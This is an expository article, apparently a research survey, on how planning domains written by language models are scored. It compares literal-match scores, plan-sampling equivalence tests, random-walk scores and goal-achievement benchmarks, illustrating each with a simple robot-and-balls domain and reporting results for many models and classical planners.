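Besides three rounds of correction, Hu and colleagues tested five ways to improve the results:

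- **More rounds of correction.** The scores of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 kept rising. Tantakoun and colleagues later found the opposite when they raised their own limit.
- **Two worked examples.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet's valid files rose from 45.5% to 78.2% and its precondition score from 37.4 to 65.6. Among valid files, however, the score only moved from 82 to 84, so the examples mostly helped it write files that parse. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on preconditions in their first drafts.
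- **Training on generated domains.** This is the training that made about half of the Llama 3.1 models' first drafts valid. The larger model's precondition score of 39.9 was higher than GPT-4o-mini's.
- **Training on records of agents at work.** This took the older Llama 2 70B from no valid domains to eight. Hu and colleagues see a link between skill at agent tasks and skill at world modelling, but eight files are little evidence for it.
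- **Descriptions that state the preconditions and effects.** GPT-4o's valid share stayed at 60.4%, while its precondition score among valid files rose from 82 to 92.

In the last experiment, about half of GPT-4o's shortfall among valid files came from having to infer conditions that the text left out. The rest remained even when the text stated those conditions, which suggests mistakes in writing them in PDDL, or flaws in the descriptions or the scoring.

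### Later results on Text2World

Like Tantakoun and colleagues' comparison of drafting methods, *Agent2World* reports results on the benchmark. Its system uses GPT-4.1-mini, with one agent searching the web for background knowledge, another writing the domain and two more testing it. The system could not open the benchmark's own web pages. 93.1% of its files were valid, and its F1 was 63.7 for preconditions and 68.2 for effects. When the same model wrote a single draft, 45.5% of files were valid, and F1 was 33.9 for preconditions and 34.9 for effects.

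Dividing by the share of valid files changes the comparison again, with the single draft scoring 75 for preconditions and the agent system 68. The agent system made many more domains usable, probably including harder ones, but its average valid file was no closer to the reference. Rounds of testing and revision raised the average F1 in 14% of the domains and lowered it in 7%. Text similarity was again misleading, since the single drafts scored 82.8 and the agent system 81.0.

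Training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,526 successful runs of the system raised the share of its files that were valid from 27.7% to 44.6%, but raised its precondition score only from 16.4 to 17.4.

*PDDLCoder* criticizes the benchmark for supplying the predicates, not requiring a matching problem file, and not checking whether plans can be carried out. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-based agents, adds that such scores are hard to extend to new domains.

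### What these scores are good for

The strongest argument for comparing literals is that it locates the fault. If a planner finds no plan in Copy 3, that result alone doesn't identify the action or condition responsible, but a literal comparison points to the extra (free) in "move". It also finds the missing deletion in Copy 4, which doesn't affect the shortest plans.

The comparison also needs no problem files and no search, so it works for a single action before the rest of the domain exists, or for a domain too large or unusual for the available planners. If the parameters match and the ARE is 0, the two actions are identical, which no finite sample of plans can establish. For this reason, Oswald and colleagues suggest using ARE alongside a test on plans. Among domains that pass the plan test, those with the highest ARE are the best ones to check for differences the test missed. In their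 experiments, better models tended to have a lower ARE, but many domains with a low ARE behaved differently from the original, and many with a higher ARE passed the plan test.

The scores can also estimate how much work a person would need to correct a file. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026) uses similarity to hand-written rules this way in a related field. The estimate is exact for the copies of the ball domain, where an ARE of 1 means that one edit restores the original. It overestimates the work for the version with "hand-empty", which is six edits away from the original but needs no correction.

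*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) shows that literal scores and tests of behaviour can disagree in both directions. It used twelve competition domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding preconditions and effects or removing some. Language models proposed repairs, and the F1 score compared their edits with those that would undo the damage. The pass rate was the share of test plans that behaved correctly, meaning that good plans worked and bad ones failed at a given step.

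The model with the best F1, GLM 5.2, reached 0.87 but passed only 82% of the tests, and 6% in one domain. A symbolic repair program passes every test by design, but its F1 was 0.49. It searches for the smallest set of edits that satisfies the tests, without using the meaning of names, so its edits often differed from those that would undo the damage. Some of these edits may be harmless alternatives, but others may be errors that the tests did not cover, which comparing literals can help find.

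## Comparing the plans two domains allow

Instead of comparing literals, a program can solve the same problems with the generated and reference domains and check whether each accepts the other's plans. Oswald and colleagues introduced this test in 2024, alongside the action reconstruction error, and called it heuristic domain equivalence (HDE). Checking every plan for every problem is impractical, so the test compares a sample of plans.

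### How the test works

1. Choose some problems that have a solution in the reference domain.
2. Convert each one into a problem for the generated domain, with the same objects, initial state and goal. This is simple if both domains use the same names for actions and for the predicates in the problem files.
3. For each problem, have a planner list the k shortest plans in the reference domain and the k shortest in the generated one. An ordinary planner returns only one plan, so Oswald and colleagues used K*, which returns as many as requested, shortest first.
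4. Have VAL check every reference plan in the generated domain, and every generated plan in the reference domain.

In the 2024 version, a domain is heuristically equivalent only if all of these checks succeed. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, replaced the verdict with a score between 0 and 1, which they used to compare ways of giving a language model feedback:

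HDE(Π, Π′) = ½ · ( |P ∩ P_Π′| / |P| + |P′ ∩ P_Π| / |P′| )

Π is the problem in the reference domain, and Π′ is its counterpart in the generated domain. P and P′ are the plans sampled for Π and Π′, and P_Π and P_Π′ are the sets of all plans for each. The first fraction is the share of sampled reference plans that work in the generated domain, and the second is the share of sampled generated plans that work in the reference domain. If the generated domain yields no plans, the second fraction counts as 0. The domain's score is the average over all problems.

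A low first share means the generated domain is over-restrictive (it forbids plans it should allow), and a low second share means it is over-permissive (it allows plans it should forbid).

### The four copies on the two-ball problem

The original ball domain has exactly two shortest plans for the two-ball problem, so k = 2 is a natural sample.

| Domain | Reference plans that work in the copy | Copy's plans that work in the reference | HDE |
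|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 (harmless extra effect) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Copy 2 ("pick" needs no free hand) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Copy 3 ("move" needs a free hand) | 0 of 2 | no plans | 0 |
| Copy 4 (old location stays true) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Copy 1 gets full marks, which it deserves. The action reconstruction error could not separate it from the other three.

Copy 2 has four plans of five actions, and in all of them the robot picks up both balls before it moves. The planner returns two of these, and both fail at the second action in the reference. Copy 3 scores 0 because every solution requires the robot to move while holding a ball. Copy 3 contains all 14 of the original's literals, but a domain file with no usable actions would also score 0.

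Copy 4 also gets full marks, although it is wrong. Its two shortest plans are the same as the original's, and neither takes the robot back to a ball it has already moved. The following plan of nine actions does:

1. pick ball1 left
2. move left right
3. drop ball1 right
4. move right left
5. pick ball1 left
6. drop ball1 left
7. pick ball2 left
8. move left right
9. drop ball2 right

In Copy 4, after step 3, ball 1 is on the right but also still on the left, so step 5 is possible and the final state satisfies the goal. In the original, step 5 fails. One such plan in the sample is enough for Copy 4 to fail the 2024 test.

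### How many plans, and for which problems

If we leave out moves from a room to itself and end every plan when it reaches the goal, Copy 4 has two plans of seven actions, none of eight and twenty of nine. Four of the nine-action plans fail in the original, so a sample must include plans of that length to contain a failing one. With 22 plans from each domain, the first share is 1, the second is 18/22, and the score is 0.91. With the same sample size, Copy 2 scores between 0.50 and 0.55, and Copy 3 still scores 0.

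The experiments in both years used up to 100 plans per problem, which is enough to detect the error in Copy 4 here but would not be enough with more balls. A one-handed robot can carry five balls across in any order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 shortest plans. A sample of 100 would contain only these plans, which all work in both domains, so Copy 4 would score 1 again. A larger problem can therefore be a weaker test, because the number of shortest plans grows much faster than the sample.

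The choice of goal matters as much. Suppose the goal is only that the robot is in the right-hand room. The shortest plan is the single action "move left right", which works in the original and in all four copies, so every copy scores 1 with k = 1. Even Copy 3 does, although its robot can never carry anything to another room. That fault appears in the next-shortest plans, where the robot picks up a ball before moving.

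Sampling more plans does not reveal every fault. If the problem contains only one ball, Copy 2 allows exactly the same plans as the original, so it passes however many are sampled. The test also uses only problems that are solvable in the reference domain, so it never includes the goal of holding both balls, which can wrongly be reached in Copy 2, or the goal of having ball 1 in both rooms, which can be reached in Copy 4 in three actions.

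Oswald and colleagues chose the shortest plans so that at least the best solutions would have to agree. But the shortest plans contain no detours, and a missing deletion often becomes apparent only when the robot returns to something it has already dealt with.

### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

A single plan that works in one domain but not in the other proves that the domains are not equivalent, because their sets of plans differ. Passing the test shows only that no difference appeared in the sampled plans. Oswald and colleagues describe passing as a necessary but not sufficient condition for equivalence.

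A generated domain can differ from the reference without being wrong. The original ball domain allows a move from left to left, and a generated domain that requires two different rooms is arguably better. If the planner treats such a move as a step like any other, only 18 of the original's 100 shortest plans that stop at the goal contain no move from a room to itself. Only these 18 work in the stricter domain, so its first share is 0.18. All of its own plans work in the original, so its second share is 1, and it scores 0.59. Copy 4, which is wrong, scores at least 0.94 with the same sample.

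The score also mixes the two kinds of failure. Copy 2, which produces plans that fail, has shares of 1 and 0 and scores 0.5. A domain that rules out all the shortest plans but allows longer, correct ones has shares of 0 and 1, so it also scores 0.5. Reporting the two shares separately would distinguish the two kinds of failure.

Average scores can also make more domains seem correct than really are. In the 2026 experiments, the domains that GPT-5-mini wrote without feedback averaged 54%, but only 17 of 160 scored 100%.

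D-VAL compares solvability instead of plans and avoids sampling. Shrinah and colleagues proved it sound and complete. HDE handles domains that D-VAL can't decide, as long as a planner can list enough plans. Listing them can take a long time, and Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu object that the plan checks limit how large a benchmark can be.

### The first results, from 2024

Oswald and colleagues first used the test on seven models that are now only of historical interest. The models were StarCoder, which was built for writing code, and six versions of Meta's LLaMA, a base and a chat version at each of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The nine domains included Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics, as well as two that were too recent to be in the models' training data.

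The models wrote one action at a time. The prompt contained the domain's predicates with explanations, three worked examples from other domains, and a one-line description of the action, for example that a hand takes one block off another. A program then replaced the correct action in the original domain with the generated one. For the ball domain, this would mean testing a generated "pick" with the original "move" and "drop". The test used two simple problems for each domain.

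The table shows what became of the generated actions, as percentages of all outputs:

| Model | Valid PDDL | No plan found | Plans found, but some fail in the other domain | Heuristically equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 79.4 | 51.4 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| LLaMA 7B | 63.1 | 47.3 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 7B chat | 44.5 | 23.6 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 82.0 | 58.6 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA 13B chat | 51.1 | 26.3 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
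| LLaMA 70B | 94.1 | 43.6 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA 70B chat | 77.8 | 39.2 | 17.3 | 21.3 |

The best model, LLaMA 70B, wrote valid PDDL in 94% of cases and an equivalent domain in 25%. Its most common failure was a domain in which the planner found no plan, as in Copy 3, which a user would notice without a reference. Of the outputs that did yield plans, about half passed the test, but a user could not tell which ones without a reference.

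As the models grew, validity also improved earlier than equivalence. Between the base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the share of valid outputs rose by 19 percentage points and the share of equivalent ones by less than three. The chat versions produced less valid PDDL than their base versions, but the two smaller chat models produced slightly more equivalent domains, although Oswald and colleagues write that the chat versions did worse across the board.

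The 25% figure is generous because every other action in the domain was already correct. A model that got each action right independently at this rate would get all three actions of the ball domain right less than 2% of the time.

More detailed descriptions made little difference. One variant also named every precondition that the action deletes. For "pick", these are that the ball is in the room and that the hand is free, the second of which is missing from Copy 2. Only StarCoder improved, by around ten points, while the LLaMA models did about as well with the short descriptions.

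Vyas and colleagues repeated this test in 2025 for their "equivalent" category. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large 2 did best. The newer benchmark by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues still uses the all-or-nothing version, with two problems per domain and 100 plans.

### Random walks instead of plans

HDE doesn't measure how close Copy 3 is to being right, because it depends on plans and Copy 3 has none. This is a problem for any method that tries to improve a domain step by step, because failing to find a plan doesn't show which action is at fault, and a score of 0 doesn't show whether the latest revision helped.

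Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, measured how often small mistakes in a domain leave the planner without a plan. They removed preconditions and effects at random from 15 correct domains. On average, the planner failed to find a plan in 14% of cases after one removal and in about 30% after three. They take this as evidence that domains are fragile, though a plan still existed after 86% of the single removals. In the ball domain, the two-ball problem has no plan if any of the four add effects is removed, but it still has one if any of the other ten literals is removed, even though the domain is then wrong.

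Their alternative is the Exploration Walk (EW), a random sequence of actions with no goal. At each step, a program picks one of the possible actions uniformly at random. It then tries the whole sequence in the other domain. As in HDE, this happens in both directions.

For a reference domain r and a generated domain g, m(r→g) is the share of walks from r that are executable in g. The program calculates this share separately for walks of one step, two steps and so on up to a maximum T, then averages over the lengths and over the problems. The score combines the two directions with a harmonic mean:

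EW = 2 / ( 1/m(r→g) + 1/m(g→r) )

Mahdavi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because some domains allow everything. Every walk from the reference works in such a domain, so the first share is 1 and an ordinary average is at least 0.5. A harmonic mean is close to 0 if either share is. It would make Copy 2's HDE on the two shortest plans 0 instead of 0.5.

Copy 3 shows how the score gives partial credit. At the start of the two-ball problem, the original allows four actions: two moves, one of them from left to left, and two picks. Copy 3 allows the same four, so all one-step walks succeed. If the first action is a move, the second one also works in Copy 3. If it is a pick, the original then allows two moves and a drop, but Copy 3 allows only the drop. The share of two-step walks that succeed is therefore

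½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

Every walk from Copy 3 works in the original, so the other share is 1. For two-step walks alone, the score would be the harmonic mean of 1 and ⅔, which is 0.8. The published formula averages each share over walk lengths before taking the harmonic mean. With a maximum length of two, the first share becomes (1 + ⅔)/2 = 5/6, and the score is 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Domain | HDE, two shortest plans | EW, walks of up to two steps |
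|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 2 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Copy 3 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Copy 4 | 1 | 1 |

Copy 2 is penalized only slightly, because a short random walk seldom includes a second pick while the hand is full. No walk of fewer than five steps from Copy 4 fails in the original. Only one in 216 of its five-step walks fails, because the robot would have to pick up a ball, carry it across, drop it, come back and reach for the same ball again, all by chance. Random walks include detours but rarely contain a long, purposeful sequence like this. By comparison, four of Copy 4's 22 shortest plans fail.

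The walks also check only whether actions are possible, not the resulting states or the goal, so a walk can succeed in both domains even if different facts are true in each afterwards. Walks in the generated domain start from the initial state in a generated problem file. If that file omits the fact "free", the robot can't pick anything up, and the score drops even if the domain is correct.

In return, the method needs only the list of objects, the names and parameters of the actions, and an environment that reports whether an action was possible. Unlike HDE, it never reads the reference file. The environment could be software with no PDDL description, although Mahdavi and colleagues tested only environments that run a PDDL domain.

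### What the walks found

Mahdavi and colleagues used EW to guide GPT-4 as it wrote a domain. For each of five draft problem files, GPT-4 wrote ten draft domains, and the program kept the one with the best score. For up to four rounds, the program then sent GPT-4 a failed walk, ending at the first impossible action, and a description of the state at that point. In Termes, the tower-building domain, one walk failed at its sixteenth action, an attempt to climb to a higher block. GPT-4 attributed the failure to a reversed comparison of the two heights, and its correction produced a working domain.

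The method, P&D-Tree, ran on ten domains with ten problems each. A problem counted as solved only if the plan from the generated files worked in the original domain and reached the goal. P&D-Tree solved 66% of the problems and had an average EW score of 0.84. A version that kept only one draft at a time solved 34% and scored 0.53, and GPT-4 planning by itself, with step-by-step reasoning, solved 29%. These figures are the best of four runs. For Floortile and a modified version of Grippers, only one run in four produced a correct domain. The English descriptions also listed each action's preconditions and effects, so GPT-4 had less to infer than in most other experiments.

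In some domains, the walks and the solved problems disagreed sharply:

| Domain | Method | Problems solved | EW score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termes | one draft at a time | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hiking | one draft at a time | 0% | 1.00 |
| Movie | one draft at a time | 100% | 0.07 |
| Floortile | P&D-Tree | 90% | 0.94 |
| Barman | P&D-Tree | 0% | 1.00 |
| Childsnack | P&D-Tree | 0% | 1.00 |
| Driverlog | P&D-Tree | 0% | 0.05 |

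According to Mahdavi and colleagues, a domain with a perfect score usually differs from the reference in very few predicates, as the Hiking domain did. Even a few differing predicates can make every plan fail. Their random walks had at most ten steps, and they list insufficient exploration by these walks as a limitation. In Barman, a random walk is unlikely to complete the particular series of steps needed to mix a cocktail.

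The score can be near zero even when every problem is solved, as in Movie, because a walk counts as failed from its first impossible action onward. If most random walks run into one unnecessary precondition, the score drops sharply, even though the planner can find plans that avoid it.

GPT-4 made an easily missed error in one draft of Grippers, which in this version has two robots with two grippers each. It wrote the predicate "free" with the gripper as its only argument, leaving out the robot. The domain then had no record of which gripper belonged to which robot, so one robot could pick up a ball with the other's gripper. Mahdavi and colleagues blame this error for the poor result of the method that kept one draft at a time, which solved 10% of the Grippers problems and scored 0.39.

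In November 2026, Liu, Kong and colleagues ran P&D-Tree again on the same ten domains with newer models. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, it solved 88% of problems on average. This figure is not comparable with the 66% from 2024, because the newer experiment counted a problem as solved as soon as a planner found a plan in the generated domain. The result for a single domain could depend heavily on the model. On Floortile, for example, P&D-Tree solved every problem with DeepSeek-v4-flash but 10% with GPT-5-mini. It still solved no Barman problems with either model. Each run over the ten domains used more than six million tokens, about five times as many as prompts that only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

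## Solvability and reaching the goal

Papers report both 66% and 88% as the share of problems solved for P&D-Tree, but the two numbers come from different tests. Readers therefore have to check which test produced a given number.

### Three results that papers call success

Three tests are in use:

- Solvability: a planner finds a plan using the generated files.
- Validation in the generated domain: a plan validator replays that plan with the same files and accepts it.
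- Goal achievement: the plan runs to the end and reaches the goal in an environment independent of the generated domain.

The five-action plan from Copy 2, in which "pick" does not require a free hand, passes the first two tests and fails the third:

1. pick ball1 left
2. pick ball2 left
3. move left right
4. drop ball1 right
5. drop ball2 right

VAL accepts all five steps in Copy 2, but a real one-handed robot stops at step 2 with ball 1 in its hand.

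| Domain | Planner finds a plan | Validator accepts it in the same domain | One-handed robot reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Copy 3 | no | | |
| Copy 4 | yes | yes | yes |

The validator accepted every plan the planner found in this table, because the planner is sound. Rosa and colleagues measured both tests for three language models in eight settings each, and in all 24 cases the share of files with a plan equaled the share with a validated plan. Validating a plan against the generated files checks the planner's software, not whether the domain is correct. A validator is more useful when it has a correct domain and the plan comes from an unreliable source, such as a language model.

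Copy 2 could also pass the third test by luck, if the planner stops at the first plan it finds and that plan is the correct seven-action one. The experiments with PDDLCoder run the planner this way because it is fast.

### NL-pddlgym

NL-pddlgym, the benchmark published with *PDDLCoder* in August 2026, measures goal achievement for domains written from text. It contains 711 problems in 23 domains, with between 3 and 310 objects per problem. The language model receives an English domain text, which outlines the task and lists the actions, and an English problem text, which gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. Neither states any predicates, parameters, preconditions or effects. People wrote the 23 domain texts and two or three problem texts for each domain. DeepSeek v4 Flash, also the main model in the experiments, wrote the remaining problem texts following the same pattern.

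Because the model chooses its own parameters, its plans don't fit the environment directly. The environment's actions take only the parameters they need, so a second language model translates the plans. In the ball domain, "move left right" would become "move right", and "pick ball1 left" would become "pick ball1". In a test of the translation on plans made from the reference files, 104 of 106 plans (98.1%) solved their problem, so the benchmark may count about one correct plan in fifty as a failure.

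The result for each problem is one of four levels:

| Level | Outcome | Example from the ball domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no syntactically valid PDDL | "pick" with a missing bracket |
| 1 | valid PDDL, but no plan | Copy 3 |
| 2 | a plan that fails in the environment | Copy 2 |
| 3 | a plan that solves the problem | the original, Copy 1 and Copy 4 |

The test set has 106 problems from four domains held out from the benchmark's training data: 20 about an elevator, 20 about the Tower of Hanoi, 30 about sorting colored rings on pegs and 36 about satellites. Their plans have between 2 and 557 steps. The ring domain is new, so the models can't have seen it in training.

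The researchers compared PDDLCoder, an agent that edits and tests its own files, with four other methods. Two were earlier methods of writing domains, NL2Plan and the draft-selection method of Yu and colleagues. In the other two, the model planned directly. With chain of thought, it reasoned step by step and then wrote a plan, and with ISR-LLM, it also checked and revised the plan. All five methods used DeepSeek v4 Flash, and each ran once on each problem.

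| Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 89.6% |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 | 45.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 | 34.9% |
| Chain of thought | | | 27 | 79 | 74.5% |
| ISR-LLM | | | 32 | 74 | 69.8% |

For NL2Plan, the planner found plans for 67 problems, but 19 of those plans failed in the environment. Measuring only solvability would have given NL2Plan a score of 63% instead of 45%.

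The earlier domain-writing methods failed on most problems at level 0, where a file does not parse. The method of Yu and colleagues has no outside program to check syntax. The researchers also tested a modified version of it, in which the model scored its own drafts, because they could not get token probabilities for DeepSeek. Its 34.9% is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than chain of thought. It solved 14 more in the satellite domain (34 against 20) and three more in the Tower of Hanoi, while chain of thought solved one more on the rings. The two methods tied on the elevator problems. Chain of thought solved no problem with more than 100 objects, because it left out actions or declined to write a plan. Since the comparison used a single run and four domains, it is better evidence about large problems than about planning in general.

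### What the ring problems show

Several rings can sit on one peg, and the robot can take only the top one, but the domain text doesn't include this. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 29 of the 30 ring problems when it planned directly by chain of thought. When it wrote domains with NL2Plan or the method of Yu and colleagues, the plans solved 10. The model evidently knew what it needed to about stacked rings but often left it out of the PDDL.

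The first domain in one published run of PDDLCoder has this omission. Its "pick" action requires the robot to be at the peg, the hand to be empty and the ring to be on that peg, but it doesn't require the ring to be on top. The planner's 11-action plan puts the yellow ring on the yellow peg, where the green ring already is, and then picks up the green ring from underneath. As with Copy 2, the files were valid and solvable but the plan was impossible.

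A language model that reviewed the plan objected, and the agent rewrote the domain so that each peg holds at most one ring. The new plan has 15 actions and works in the environment, so the run is a level 3 success. But the new domain is too restrictive. If five rings sat on five pegs in the wrong places, the robot could lift one but could only put it back on the same peg. The real robot could temporarily stack it on another ring. This flaw doesn't affect the score, because PDDLCoder writes a new domain for every problem and the benchmark tests each domain only on its own problem.

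### The same methods with other models

The researchers repeated the comparison with five other open models. The first results column in the table gives the number of problems, out of 106, for which a planner found a plan from PDDLCoder's files. The other columns give the number for which the plan solved the problem.

| Language model | PDDLCoder, plan found | PDDLCoder | NL2Plan | Yu and colleagues | Chain of thought | ISR-LLM |
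|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 104 | 95 | 48 | 37 | 79 | 74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96 | 65 | 61 | 50 | 21 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77 | 56 | 5 | 25 | 19 | 46 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 60 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | not run |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Solvability is least reliable when the language model is weak. With Qwen 3.6 35B, the planner found a plan for 57% of the problems, but the plan worked for only 10% of all problems.

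The ranking of the other methods also changes from model to model. With Gemma 4 31B, NL2Plan beat both direct methods and came within four problems of PDDLCoder, a difference too small to mean much in a single run. With gpt-oss-120b, NL2Plan solved 5 problems and ISR-LLM solved 46. The 45.3% and 74.5% results for DeepSeek v4 Flash therefore don't show that direct planning generally beats the older ways of writing a domain.

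### Operational success

Outside a benchmark, a user usually has neither a simulator nor a reference file. Rosa and colleagues defined a test for this situation, which they call operational success, for problem files that a language model writes for an already correct domain. A file succeeds if it parses, uses the domain's names and types properly, lets a planner find a plan that VAL accepts, and passes a language model's check against the description.

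On samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, they set this test beside the exact test of equivalence, which needs the reference:

| Model | Planner finds a plan | Operational success | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, worked example | 83% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5, worked example | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
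| Opus 4.7, worked example | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When GPT-4.1-mini was given no example, at least 46% of its files that passed the operational test described a different problem. For the two stronger models, the test and the reference nearly agree. Rosa and colleagues caution that much of their benchmark text is formal and already close to PDDL, which makes agreement easier.

If the generated problem file for the ball task leaves at(ball2, right) out of the goal, the file still parses, the planner returns the three actions that move ball 1, and VAL accepts them. Only the critic, the language model that compares the file with the description, could detect the omission, and it is the unreliable part of the test.

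The critic can also reject correct files. In three other domains, 18% of the files from GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference but failed the operational test. A file that matches a solvable reference should have a plan, so the critic probably caused most of these failures.

The critic is the only part of the test that checks what a plan should minimize. In domains with numbers or durations, a problem file can minimize fuel when the user wanted to minimize time, and a planner will still find a plan. Given a worked example in these domains, Opus 4.7 reached 100% operational success while 22% of its files matched the reference, a gap similar to GPT-5.5's, though the strict match also rejects files with harmless differences.

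### Arguments for writing a model

If a language model can write a plan directly, a user might skip the domain file altogether. Researchers give three main reasons not to.

A sound planner's plan is certain to work if the domain is faithful, but a language model's plan has no such guarantee. If a trusted domain already exists, VAL can check the language model's plans against it and discard the bad ones, so the plans that pass are as reliable as a planner's. This approach loses completeness, because a language model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. If no trusted domain exists, planning with a generated one doesn't guarantee that the plans will work either, but the domain is a short file, so a person can read it and correct its mistakes.

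Another reason is that a domain can be reused. Once it exists, a planner can solve each new problem in it, and the model only has to write the problem file. This could save many tokens, but creating the domain also uses many. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder used on average about 206,000 tokens per problem, most of them input, while chain of thought used about 10,000. Counting input and output tokens equally, a domain would have to replace about 20 direct plans before it saved any tokens, and more once the problem files are included. Results on NL-pddlgym don't show whether reuse saves tokens, because PDDLCoder starts over for each problem.

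The third reason is scale. With n balls and two rooms, the ball domain has 3n + 3 possible facts and 2ⁿ(n + 2) reachable states:

| Balls | Possible facts | Reachable states | Actions in the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| 20 | 63 | about 23 million | 79 |
| 100 | 303 | about 1.3 × 10³² | 399 |

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the argument in general form in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*. With n objects and predicates of r arguments, the number of facts grows like nʳ, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts. A model that writes a problem file only has to list facts, while a model that plans has to find a path through the states.

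The ball domain also shows the limit of this argument. Its shortest plan for 100 balls has 399 actions, but it is easy to write by repeating "pick, move, drop, move". The number of states matters for a program that searches without a strategy, but the length of the plan matters more for a model that recognizes the pattern.

### Testing the scaling argument

Jiang and colleagues tested three models on 200 block-stacking problems with 5 to 100 blocks. The models received the domain in both English and PDDL. When they planned directly, all three solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems. When they wrote problem files for a planner, Gemini 3 Flash solved 100% at every size up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks and fell to 30% at 100.

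These scores measure different things. The symbolic planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared the generated files with the reference files and counted an exact match as a correct plan. The 100% shows that Gemini 3 Flash can copy a long description into PDDL without a mistake, but not that the user would have received a plan.

They also pointed out that benchmark descriptions usually have about one phrase for each line of PDDL, while people describe large problems briefly. "All hundred balls start in the left room" states a hundred facts in one sentence. On 270 such problems from four domains, direct planning scored close to zero, and many models also became less reliable at writing the problem file. In a domain about serving sandwiches to children, the two stronger models got 80% and 90% of the files right with 300 children but could not finish those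 with 1,000. To fix this, they had the model write a short Python program that prints the problem file. With this method, the strongest models got every file right in the main tests, and the amount of reasoning stayed about the same as the problems grew.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for dividing the work between a language model and a symbolic planner. The study tested smaller open models, of up to 27 billion parameters, on eight kinds of questions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. They hardly improved the answers about which facts can ever become true, or about landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as carry(ball1) in the two-ball problem. Writing preconditions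 and effects draws on knowledge about single steps, and a symbolic planner handles the rest.

### Frontier models as direct planners

The belief that language models can't plan took hold largely in 2023, when Valmeekam and colleagues published the benchmark PlanBench. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, but the models of the time failed many of them.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp later tested much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and the current version includes models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight competition domains, some with hundreds of objects. Each model received the PDDL domain and problem files, two examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes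 per problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
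| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The last column comes from a version in which random strings replace every name, so that a model can't rely on the meaning of words like "stack". Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, but GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152. In four of the domains, Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognized the puzzle anyway. In the other four it never did, and it still solved nearly as many problems as before.

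Gemini 3.1 Pro and the classical planner each lead in four domains. A user who could pick the best of the three classical planners for each domain in advance would solve 253 problems. The classical planners typically take seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models tested, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The advantage of language models is clearest where a simple strategy repeats. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on block-stacking problems with a known shortest plan. In most of them, each tower contains at most one target block, and the shortest plan has

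C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

actions, where T is the set of target blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does stacking each target after the first. Four targets under three blocks each need 24 + 6 = 30 actions.

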